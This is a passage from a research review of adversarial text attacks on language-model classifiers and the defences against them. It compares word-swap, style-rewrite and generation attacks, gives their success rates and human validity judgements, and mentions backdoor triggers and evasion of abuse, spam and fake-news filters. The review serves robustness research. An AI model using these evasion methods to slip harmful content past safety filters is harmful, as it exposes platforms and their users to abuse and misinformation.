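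Morris and colleagues questioned earlier studies' use of similarity ratings because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. Instead, they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. One of its rewrites changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". GeneticAttack, which repeatedly selects and recombines synonym substitutions, averaged 2.70.

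Half of TextFooler's rewrites had more errors than the original text, according to the grammar checker LanguageTool. Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### What stricter thresholds cost

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its constraints. They used human ratings to choose new minimum cosine similarities, 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also rejected any change in which LanguageTool found a new error. The original minimum for words was lower, 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues and 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues.

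| Attack on BERT | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original constraints | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter constraints | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success rate, original constraints | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, stricter constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The ratings rose from about "not sure" to about "agree", but attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points. The altered film reviews also became harder to spot, and judges were right 58.8 per cent of the time.

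To see which constraint mattered most, the researchers removed each in turn and kept the other two.

| Constraint removed | Success on IMDB | Success on Yelp | Success on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The grammar check hardly affected success. But without the constraint on word pairs, the attack worked on 87.1 per cent of IMDB reviews, even though every altered text had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. This is a problem for attacks that regenerate a whole sentence, because they can't use such a constraint.

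Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to word-swapping attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But a low success rate under strict thresholds doesn't show that few adversarial examples exist. Similarity scores are unreliable, so the thresholds also exclude some faithful rewrites that a better measure might accept. The share of reviews open to a faithful attack could therefore be well above 13.9 per cent.

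TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also had looser constraints. In the same experiments, Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under identical constraints on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Constraints | Search | Attack success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 3,226 |
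| Stricter | TextFooler | 10.6% | 27 |
| Stricter | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search is slightly better in both cases, but it needs at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints changed attack success by more than 80 points, compared with at most four points for changing the search.

### Readers who judge the label

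Morris and colleagues measured whether the whole meaning survived. An attacker who needs only the correct label to survive loses much less. In the survey of 378 people, Dyrmishi and colleagues found large differences between word-level attacks:

| Text | Validity | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
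| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

TextFooler's validity is close to that of unaltered reviews, although readers thought its changes only partly preserved the meaning. This is possible because a review can lose details and still be clearly favourable.

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack choose replacement words using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The predicted word fits the sentence but may mean the opposite of the original. Of the nine attacks in the survey, BAE raised the second-least suspicion, but its texts kept their label only slightly more often than chance. FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, did well on both measures, so adversarial text can seem natural and still keep its label.

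Readers found 45 per cent of the altered words in the texts they suspected. Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but it had no measurable effect on validity. This suggests that limiting the number of changed words helps to hide an attack but does not protect the label, since one badly chosen word can reverse a review's meaning. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and people may notice less in longer ones.

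### Valid success for sentence-level attacks

Attacks that rewrite whole sentences did worse when people checked the labels. Qi and colleagues sampled 200 adversarial film reviews each from StyleAdv, SCPN and GAN (the latent-space attack of Zhao and colleagues). Three annotators judged by majority vote whether each review had the same sentiment as its original. Multiplying the share that did (validity) by the attack's success rate on BERT estimates how often the attack finds a genuine adversarial example.

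| Attack | Attack success rate on BERT | Validity | Estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 26.4% | 3% | 1% |
| SCPN | 52.8% | 43% | 23% |
| StyleAdv | 91.5% | 49.5% | 45% |

The estimate assumes that the sampled texts are typical of the attacks on BERT. Qi and colleagues attacked three victim models but do not state which one the samples came from.

StyleAdv finds about twice as many genuine adversarial examples as SCPN, but almost all of that advantage comes from its higher success rate. The 6.5-point difference in validity is within the margin of error, which is about ten points either way with 200 texts per method. So it isn't clear that changing style preserves sentiment any better than changing syntax.

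GAN's 3 per cent is plausible, even though about half of random reviews would match the original's sentiment, because the attack returns only texts that change the victim model's answer. If GAN's rewrites had nothing to do with the originals, BERT, which is 91.7 per cent accurate on these reviews, would change its answer mainly when the sentiment really had changed, and only about 8 per cent of the returned texts would be valid. Many of GAN's texts are also barely readable, and annotators may have rejected those too.

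Similar reasoning may help explain why SCPN's validity was 77.1 per cent when Iyyer and colleagues tested it. Their victim model was a weaker recurrent network, which makes more genuine errors for an attack to find. They also filtered the paraphrases and asked people to label each text rather than compare it with the original, so the victim model is not the only difference.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give another reason to doubt high success rates for restyled text in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They studied backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants altered training examples so that a trigger, such as a poetic style, later makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose. Restyled film reviews received that label 79 to 85 per cent of the time even from classifiers trained without planted examples. Shen and colleagues found that the restyling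 had changed the correct label of some reviews. Judging by perplexity, 21.1 per cent of the texts in the poetry version were too unlike the training data to be a fair test.

However, these rates are surprisingly high. On news stories, an ordinary BERT classifier gave a single poetic rewrite the chosen label 82 per cent of the time. StyleAdv succeeded on only 58 per cent, even though it had up to 50 attempts and any wrong label counted. Shen and colleagues do not account for this difference, so their explanation for the errors is more useful than their exact rates.

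### Buying quality with queries

An attacker can also use more computation in the search. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an attack that explores several partly altered texts at once. At each step, a masked language model proposes b replacements for an important word in each of k texts, where k is the beam width, and the attack keeps the k results that mislead the victim model most. Once the attack has enough successes, it returns the one closest to the original according to BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity.

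They tested different widths on 30 passages from a propaganda-detection dataset, setting b equal to k. The victim model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, that had already been trained on adversarial examples.

| Beam width | Queries per text | Attack success rate | BLEURT similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 40 | 3,657 | 100% | 0.60 |
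| 60 | 7,152 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 100% | 0.63 |

Success and similarity are both higher with the widest beam than with the narrowest, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one for the other. But the widest beam needs 31 times as many queries and adds only 0.05 to similarity, and most of the gain in success comes at a width of 20. Few attackers could send 16,500 versions of one post to a real filter without attracting attention.

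Human judges rated the attack's texts much less favourably than the BLEURT scores would suggest. In a contest that used fact-checking claims, they found that only 7 per cent of the texts preserved the meaning, while 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on RoBERTa, which had a success rate of 100 per cent and a similarity of 0.84 in the automatic evaluation on fact-checking. In one example, a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became a claim that it "stopped being pants".

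Fazla and colleagues suspect that large beam widths caused many of the incoherent replacements, although similarity rose with beam width in their test. Both could be true if some kinds of nonsense don't lower the BLEURT score.

### Steering a language model

Q-FAKER, by contrast, never queries the victim model. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, keep the first half of a text and let GPT-2 write the rest. To steer it, they add a small classifier to GPT-2 and train this on a different dataset for the same task. At each word, the classifier's gradients adjust GPT-2's internal state to make the wrong label more likely. The attack then combines the steered probabilities p̃ with the unsteered ones p:

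p_mix(w) ∝ p(w)^(1−λ) · p̃(w)^λ.

With λ = 0, the text comes from ordinary GPT-2, and with λ = 1, it comes from the steered version alone. The ordinary model is included to keep the text fluent, but it has very little influence at λ = 0.97, the value that Na and colleagues chose. For example, if the ordinary model gives a word a probability of 0.20 and the steered model gives it 0.05, the mixture before rescaling is 0.10 at λ = 0.5 but 0.052 at λ = 0.97.

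In their tests on toxic comments, raising λ improved success only slightly. The share of the original text that they kept, r, mattered much more. Reducing r below 0.5 raised the success rate but sharply lowered the similarity to the original. They chose r = 0.5. With a single attempt per text, the attack then succeeded on 54.6 and 43.3 per cent of texts from two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but on only 5.1 and 0.7 per cent of those from two spam datasets.

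The algorithm gives GPT-2 only the first half of the original, so anything in the second half survives only if GPT-2 happens to write something like it. In one published example, a sentence placing two people in "enrons office of the chairman" becomes a readable sentence that places them in "the same enrons group" and no longer mentions the office.

People nevertheless rated the rewrites fairly well. On one of the sensitive-information datasets, four evaluators scored preservation of meaning at 3.84 out of 5, and they correctly labelled 82 per cent of the rewrites and 84 per cent of the originals. That suggests high validity for this task, although the sample had only 50 pairs, and the unchanged half may often be enough to determine the label.

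### What perplexity misses

Na and colleagues report that Q-FAKER's rewrites of product reviews have a perplexity of 26, compared with 1,281 for BERT-Attack. The difference is large enough to show that Q-FAKER's texts are more predictable, but that may be because they contain less information.

An attack that selects for low perplexity can lose meaning while its fluency score improves. Suppose a ten-token sentence in a restaurant review names an unusual dish, and a language model gives that token a probability of 0.001. If a rewrite replaces it with "food", which has a probability of 0.1, and nothing else changes, perplexity falls by a factor of (0.1/0.001)^(1/10), or about 1.58. That is a 37 per cent reduction, even though the sentence no longer says what the reviewer ate.

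Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare because the score depends on the language model that computes it, as it did for CAT-Gen. Language models also split words into tokens differently, which changes the number of tokens in the average. A few bad texts can also dominate the result. For example, nine texts with a perplexity of 50 and one with 10,000 average 1,045. The calculation itself is sometimes doubtful. In the Q-FAKER tests, a rival attack called CT-GAT has a perplexity of 2.75 on hateful tweets, which is equivalent to choosing each token from fewer than three equally likely options. Yet CT-GAT produces misspellings such as "ofifce", which language models usually find hard to predict. Either the output was very repetitive or the formula was different, as with the missing exponential in the figures of Ren and colleagues.

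Xu and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first was a version of BERT that had learned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They then used the probability P(s) that a language model gives to a sentence s of |s| tokens, with an adjustment for length:

score(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|)/6)^0.8.

Without the adjustment for length, long sentences would score badly because each extra token multiplies the total probability by another number below 1. Xu and colleagues report the difference between the altered text's score and the original's, so an attack is not penalised when the original was already odd. They also leave out failed attacks, which would make the average look better because they may have changed nothing. This is fairer than comparing raw perplexity, but replacing the unusual dish with "food" would still improve the score.

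Grammar checkers also miss errors that people notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people saw new grammatical errors in 40.6 per cent of adversarial texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 per cent.

### Whether an attack must go unnoticed

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial text has to be imperceptible. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks the same as the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Most of the dispute is about a third requirement, that readers should not suspect any alteration.

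*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires attacks to be hard for people to notice, but accepts automatic measures of this because human checks are expensive. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) allows noticeable errors only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. It argues that a practical attack must keep the original meaning and use correct grammar, because readers and grammar-checking software can spot invalid words.

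Dyrmishi and colleagues judge attacks by whether they achieve what the attacker wants from the reader. A phishing email has to get past a filter and then persuade someone to trust it, so it fails if awkward vocabulary makes the recipient suspicious. The same applies to fake news. By this standard, the word-level attacks they tested are impractical, since readers thought a computer had altered 60 per cent of the texts.

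Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that attacks on security filters need not be imperceptible. Someone sending abuse wants the message to get past the filter and be understood, and does not care whether the victim notices a stray space in an insult. They rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the text fluent. They also point out that real attackers often use simple tricks that require no knowledge of language models.

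They built ROCKET to imitate such attackers. It misspells words, inserts spaces or symbols, and adds distracting words such as "peace". It needs only the filter's decision, not a confidence score. On a dataset of offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4 per cent of the time with about 19 queries per text, compared with 10.4 per cent and 78 queries for TextFooler. On one spam dataset, however, it succeeded on only 1.1 per cent of emails.

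The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. Both put preserving the intended meaning first. A misspelled insult can still work because its target doesn't have to mistake it for an ordinary message, but a phishing email depends on that mistake. Requiring every attack to be imperceptible would therefore exclude realistic abuse, while dropping the requirement altogether would count many useless phishing emails as successes.

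Style attacks can produce text that is fluent but still conspicuous. A film review in Biblical English may have good grammar and a reasonable perplexity, but it would look out of place on an ordinary review site. An attacker who needs to avoid suspicion has to choose styles that suit the place where the text will appear, which leaves fewer rewrites to try. StyleAdv's success rate comes from five conspicuous styles and up to 50 attempts, so it gives little idea of how often rewrites in less conspicuous styles would work.

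## Using separated representations and adversarial text to make models robust

Invalid adversarial texts are a problem for defenders too. A common defence is to add adversarial texts to the victim model's training data, each with the label of its original, and retrain the model. If rewriting a text has changed its correct label, the model is trained on a wrong one. Another approach is to redesign the classifier to ignore the features an attacker can easily alter.

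### Training on generated attacks

Wang and colleagues added attacks from CAT-Gen, which changes the product in a review, to the training data of their sentiment classifier. They did the same with two word-swapping attacks, then tested each retrained classifier on 1,000 held-out attacks of each kind. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Tested on | No attacks added | TextFooler added | NL-adv added | CAT-Gen added |
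|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| TextFooler attacks | 84.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| NL-adv attacks | 82.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| CAT-Gen attacks | 49.3% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |

Training on CAT-Gen's attacks raises accuracy on further CAT-Gen attacks by 43 points but does not help against TextFooler. Training on either word-swapping attack helps against the other, probably because both take replacements from neighbouring word vectors, but it adds at most 3.4 points against CAT-Gen. Training therefore protects mainly against the kind of change in the training data. All the test attacks were also made against the original classifier, and a new search against the retrained one might have found others.

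Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased their training sets with SCPN, which restructures sentences to fit syntactic templates. The table shows how many examples had at least one paraphrase that changed the model's prediction from correct to incorrect, before and after retraining.

| Task | Paraphrases added | Broken, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | SCPN | 41.8%, 31.4% | 83.1%, 83.0% |
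| SST (sentiment) | Back-translation | 20.2%, 20.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |
| SICK (entailment) | SCPN | 33.8%, 19.8% | 82.1%, 82.7% |
| SICK (entailment) | Back-translation | 20.4%, 11.2% | 82.1%, 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the number of broken examples by a quarter on SST and by two-fifths on SICK, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Iyyer and colleagues caution that the training and test paraphrases used the same templates, so the result may not extend to other sentence structures.

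Morris and colleagues found no clear benefit from training on examples produced by word-swapping attacks. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the researchers' version with stricter constraints produced 825. They added each set to the original data, trained BERT from five random starting points, and attacked the retrained models again. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while the stricter ones slightly raised it.

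Robustness varied a lot between starting points, and even between passes through the same data, so a single training run can show an improvement by chance. Morris and colleagues suggest this is one reason the original TextFooler paper reported an improvement. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Iyyer and colleagues report how much their results vary between runs.

The number of changes an attacker can choose from may also matter. SCPN tried ten templates per sentence, and a model can learn to handle them. TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements per word, which gives up to 125,000 combinations for three words, and a model that has learned to resist one combination may still fail on another.

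### How wrong labels distort the results

Label errors could produce a gain like CAT-Gen's. The held-out set contains only texts that the original classifier got wrong, and there are only two labels, so the label marked as correct is always the opposite of the original prediction. A retrained classifier could score 100 per cent by detecting CAT-Gen's rather awkward prose and reversing its usual prediction. It would still do well on real reviews, which read differently, but would gain nothing against TextFooler.

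The results in the table fit this explanation, but they also fit a classifier that has learned to ignore product names. A simple test could distinguish the two using the many CAT-Gen rewrites that do not fool the original classifier. A classifier that had learned to reverse its answers would get these wrong, while one that had learned to ignore product names would get them right.

Label errors can also hide an improvement. Only 77.1 per cent of SCPN's adversarial film reviews kept their original label, so the model may have correctly classified some of the examples still counted as broken after retraining. The training labels are probably more accurate, because Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased every training sentence, whereas the 77.1 per cent figure covers only paraphrases that had fooled the model.

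Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for Morris and colleagues' result, since readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave reviews altered by TextFooler the expected label almost as often as unaltered ones. The stricter examples did not help either, but there were only a ninth as many, so the comparison can't show whether better examples make better training data.

### Separating robust from non-robust features

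*Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2022) builds separated representations into the classifier. It starts from a theory that image classifiers learn any feature that predicts the label in their training data. Some of these features are robust, while others predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. A classifier that used only the robust ones should be harder to fool.

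Their method, DTRL, passes BERT's vector for a text X through two small networks. One produces a vector zᵣ for the robust features and the other a vector zₙ for the non-robust ones, with 24 or 32 numbers each. To derive a training objective, Zhao and Mao use the variation of information,

VI(U; V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2·I(U; V),

where H is entropy and I is mutual information. It is 0 when each variable determines the other. Like a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality:

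VI(X; zᵣ) + VI(X; zₙ) ≥ VI(zᵣ; zₙ).

The two sides are equal when zᵣ and zₙ divide the information in X between them. Substituting the definition shows that the gap is

2H(X) + 2·[I(zᵣ; zₙ) − I(X; zᵣ) − I(X; zₙ)].

H(X) is fixed for a given dataset, so training only has to reduce the part in square brackets. Its first term penalises overlap between the vectors, and the other two reward vectors that retain information about the text.

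Nothing so far determines which vector is the robust one. Zhao and Mao therefore bring in two labels. Y is the task label, such as positive or negative, and A records whether a text is natural or altered by an attack. They minimise

I(zᵣ; zₙ) − I(zᵣ; Y) − I(zₙ; A).

This is an upper bound on the part in brackets, because zᵣ can't contain more information about Y than about X, and zₙ can't contain more about A than about X. But after the substitution, zᵣ needs only the information that predicts the sentiment, and zₙ only the information that indicates an attack, so together they need not retain the rest of the sentence's content.

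Computing these terms exactly is impractical, so three small networks estimate them:

- A task classifier predicts Y from zᵣ. A low loss guarantees that zᵣ contains information about Y.
- A domain classifier does the same for A and zₙ.
- A discriminator receives pairs of vectors, some from the same text and some shuffled between texts. If zᵣ and zₙ are independent, shuffling makes no difference, so the encoders learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

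Separated representations may still depend on each other even if a discriminator fails to detect it, just as a content vector may still contain style information that an adversary fails to detect. In Zhao and Mao's plots, the robust vectors still cluster partly by whether an attack altered the text.

The altered training texts came from TextFooler and DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and under new attacks by the same two methods. "Augmentation" means training BERT on unaltered and altered texts without separating the representations.

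| Data | Method | Unaltered | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 86.5% | 15.3% | 4.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Augmentation | 82.8% | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DTRL | 87.0% | 35.0% | 19.3% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.4% | 17.7% | 4.4% |
| SST-2 | Augmentation | 93.5% | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| SST-2 | DTRL | 92.2% | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.1% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
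| SNLI | Augmentation | 89.6% | 17.0% | 5.1% |
| SNLI | DTRL | 89.7% | 24.1% | 14.6% |

DTRL is 7 to 18 percentage points more accurate under attack than augmentation, and it loses almost no accuracy on unaltered text. In one example, TextFooler changed "the most hopelessly monotonous film of the year" to "the most lethally fanfare film of the year". BERT changed its classification from negative to positive, while DTRL still classified the text as negative. However, most attacks on DTRL succeed. Zhao and Mao also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on the test set, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

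The split seems to fit the training attacks better than attacks in general. DTRL gains 13 to 23 points over BERT against the training attacks, DeepWordBug and TextFooler. Zhao and Mao also tried four other attacks on each dataset, and the gain was 2.2 points or less in six of the twelve comparisons. The two largest of these twelve gains, 15 and 19 points, were both on Rotten Tomatoes, against attacks that swap synonyms.

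DTRL also doesn't fit the theory that non-robust features predict the task label in ordinary text, because zₙ learns to recognise tampering, such as misspellings and odd synonyms. A fluent review in Biblical English has neither, and the training doesn't teach zᵣ to ignore that style. Zhao and Mao did not test an attack that changes style, so DTRL can't be read as separating content from style.

### Compressing the representation

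Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, do without a second vector. They insert a layer after BERT that produces a compressed vector T, and minimise

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T).

The first term rewards T for predicting the label, and the second penalises all the information T retains about the text. In practice, the training loss is the usual classification loss plus β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an upper bound on I(X; T). The penalty is meant to make the model discard features with little bearing on the label, including many that an attacker would exploit.

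This training needs no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy when TextFooler may change at most 15 per cent of the words.

| Data | BERT, unaltered | Bottleneck, unaltered | BERT, attacked | Bottleneck, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% |
| AG's News | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% |

The limit on changed words accounts for part of this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on SST-2, accuracy fell to 21.1 per cent for the bottleneck model and 5.6 per cent for BERT. The bottleneck model therefore gained 15.5 points over BERT, compared with 13.4 for DTRL on the same data. The experiments differ in their details, but they suggest that compression alone can protect against TextFooler about as well as explicitly splitting the representation.

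As β rises and the layer compresses more, accuracy under attack first improves, then declines because the layer starts to discard evidence about the label. Positive and negative reviews move closer together in the compressed space, so a smaller change is enough to turn one into the other.

### Disentanglement for named-entity recognition

Separated representations can also help a defender find better training examples. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues study models that mark the people, places and organisations in a text. They want to attack the words that matter most to the model's output. But when they ranked words by importance in CoNLL-2003, a news dataset, 98.9 per cent of the top-ranked words were not part of a name, compared with 83.2 per cent of all words. Attacking only the top-ranked words would therefore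 leave weaknesses involving the names themselves unexplored.

They therefore train an autoencoder to rebuild the vectors E of the names while a discriminator tries to recover the vectors C of the other words from the compressed version. The loss is

MSE(E, Ê) − β · MSE(C, Ĉ),

where MSE is the mean squared error and Ê and Ĉ are the two reconstructions. With the new vectors, the share of other words among the most important falls to 81.3 per cent. The attack replaces a name with another of the same type from the Wikidata database, and any other word with a suggestion from GPT-2. When it may replace one word per sentence, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without disentanglement.

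The researchers then trained the recognition model on these attacks, which improved its F1 score under attack by about 8 per cent on CoNLL-2003 and 18 per cent on OntoNotes. F1 combines how many names the model finds with how many of its answers are right. The gains come from adversarial training, since the recognition model itself has no separated representation. The researchers did not train it on attacks made without separated representations, so it is unknown how much these contributed to the gains. They also do not report how the training affects F1 on unaltered text.

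### Training a detector to ignore style

Fake-news detectors often rely on style, because false stories tend to be more sensational. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, exploited this by having GPT-3.5 rewrite false stories in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of a tabloid, the *National Enquirer*. Their defence, SheepDog, adds two rewrites of every training article, one sober and one sensational. A style alignment loss penalises the detector when its prediction for either rewrite differs from its prediction for the original. Another loss trains it to predict reasons a story is false, such as a lack of credible sources. The table gives F1 scores, with RoBERTa as the ordinary detector.

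| Data | RoBERTa, unaltered | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, unaltered | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Ignoring style does not hurt performance on unaltered articles here, and it helps considerably on LUN. The LUN test articles come from publishers absent from the training data, so habits learned from particular publishers are of little use. The rewrites provide most of the protection against restyling. Without them, the score on restyled LUN articles drops to 53.3, but without the predicted reasons it is still 84.8.

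*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) searches for rewriting instructions instead of using fixed tones as SheepDog does. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes 30 instructions, and the method keeps three that confuse the current detector, differ from one another and mostly preserve the story's meaning. It measures confusion by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random false story as more suspect than a random true one. The method looks for an AUC near 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. It avoids instructions that push the AUC much lower, reversing the detector's predictions, because they may have changed the story's content.

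On PolitiFact stories rewritten in four newspaper styles, the average AUC was 0.855 for an ordinary detector, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.940 for the new method, AdStyle. On unaltered stories, AdStyle scored 0.946 and the ordinary detector 0.936. When Gemini-Pro wrote the attacks instead of GPT-3.5, which had written the training texts, AdStyle's score fell to 0.912, still well above the ordinary detector's 0.831.

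Some of the selected instructions are hard to follow without changing a story's correct label. One is to use "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror". A true report rewritten that way would probably contain falsehoods, but it is still labelled true in the training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *MPAT* that a model forced to treat similar texts alike may extend a label to texts that belong to another class. The scores on unaltered stories give no sign of this, but they would not show whether the detector now accepts as true a story that rewriting has made false.

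The 2026 paper *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* describes a similar defence for detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. A language model rewrites each hidden instruction three times in each of seven styles, but not the rest of the document, so a detector could learn to treat the model's prose as a sign of malice. SheepDog avoids this problem by rewriting both true and false stories.

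### Removing style before classification

A defender can instead rewrite every incoming text in a plain style and classify the result. Yang and colleagues tested this against their own attack, which edits an answer's style so that a language model judge scores it higher. They found that the rewriting can work in simple cases, such as judging chatbot answers. But it may distort honest answers, it requires an extra model call for every text, and it removes style that the judge should consider in tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper.

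Some tasks rely on style as evidence. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) compares detectors of machine-written text under paraphrasing and other attacks. Training a language model to evade one detector, FastDetectGPT, lowered that detector's AUC from 0.65 to 0.35, while a detector based on style embeddings remained effective under every type of attack tested. A defence that removed style would disable the more robust detector.

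### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Zhao and Mao, like Zhang and colleagues, ran their attacks against the defended models themselves, which is a harder test than reusing old adversarial texts. But the attacks followed their usual procedure. An attacker who knew about DTRL could look for edits that its domain classifier mistakes for natural text, since the model never learned to discount such edits. Zhao and Mao acknowledge that their way of separating features could help people design new attacks.

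The style defences have been tested against weaker attacks. Park and colleagues prompted a language model to rewrite stories to evade detection, but this was less effective than imitating newspaper styles (the ordinary detector's AUC was 0.888 against the rewrites and 0.855 against the imitations). The rewriting model had no access to the detector's outputs, so it could not keep revising until a rewrite worked, as StyleAdv does.

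A defender can also use evidence that rewriting the text does not change. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), the AUC of a classifier based on tweets fell from 0.842 to 0.785 when the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to match people's use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The AUC of a classifier based on account behaviour stayed at 0.981. However, the rewriting left that behaviour unchanged, and a bot operator who knew about the classifier could also try to imitate a human account's history.
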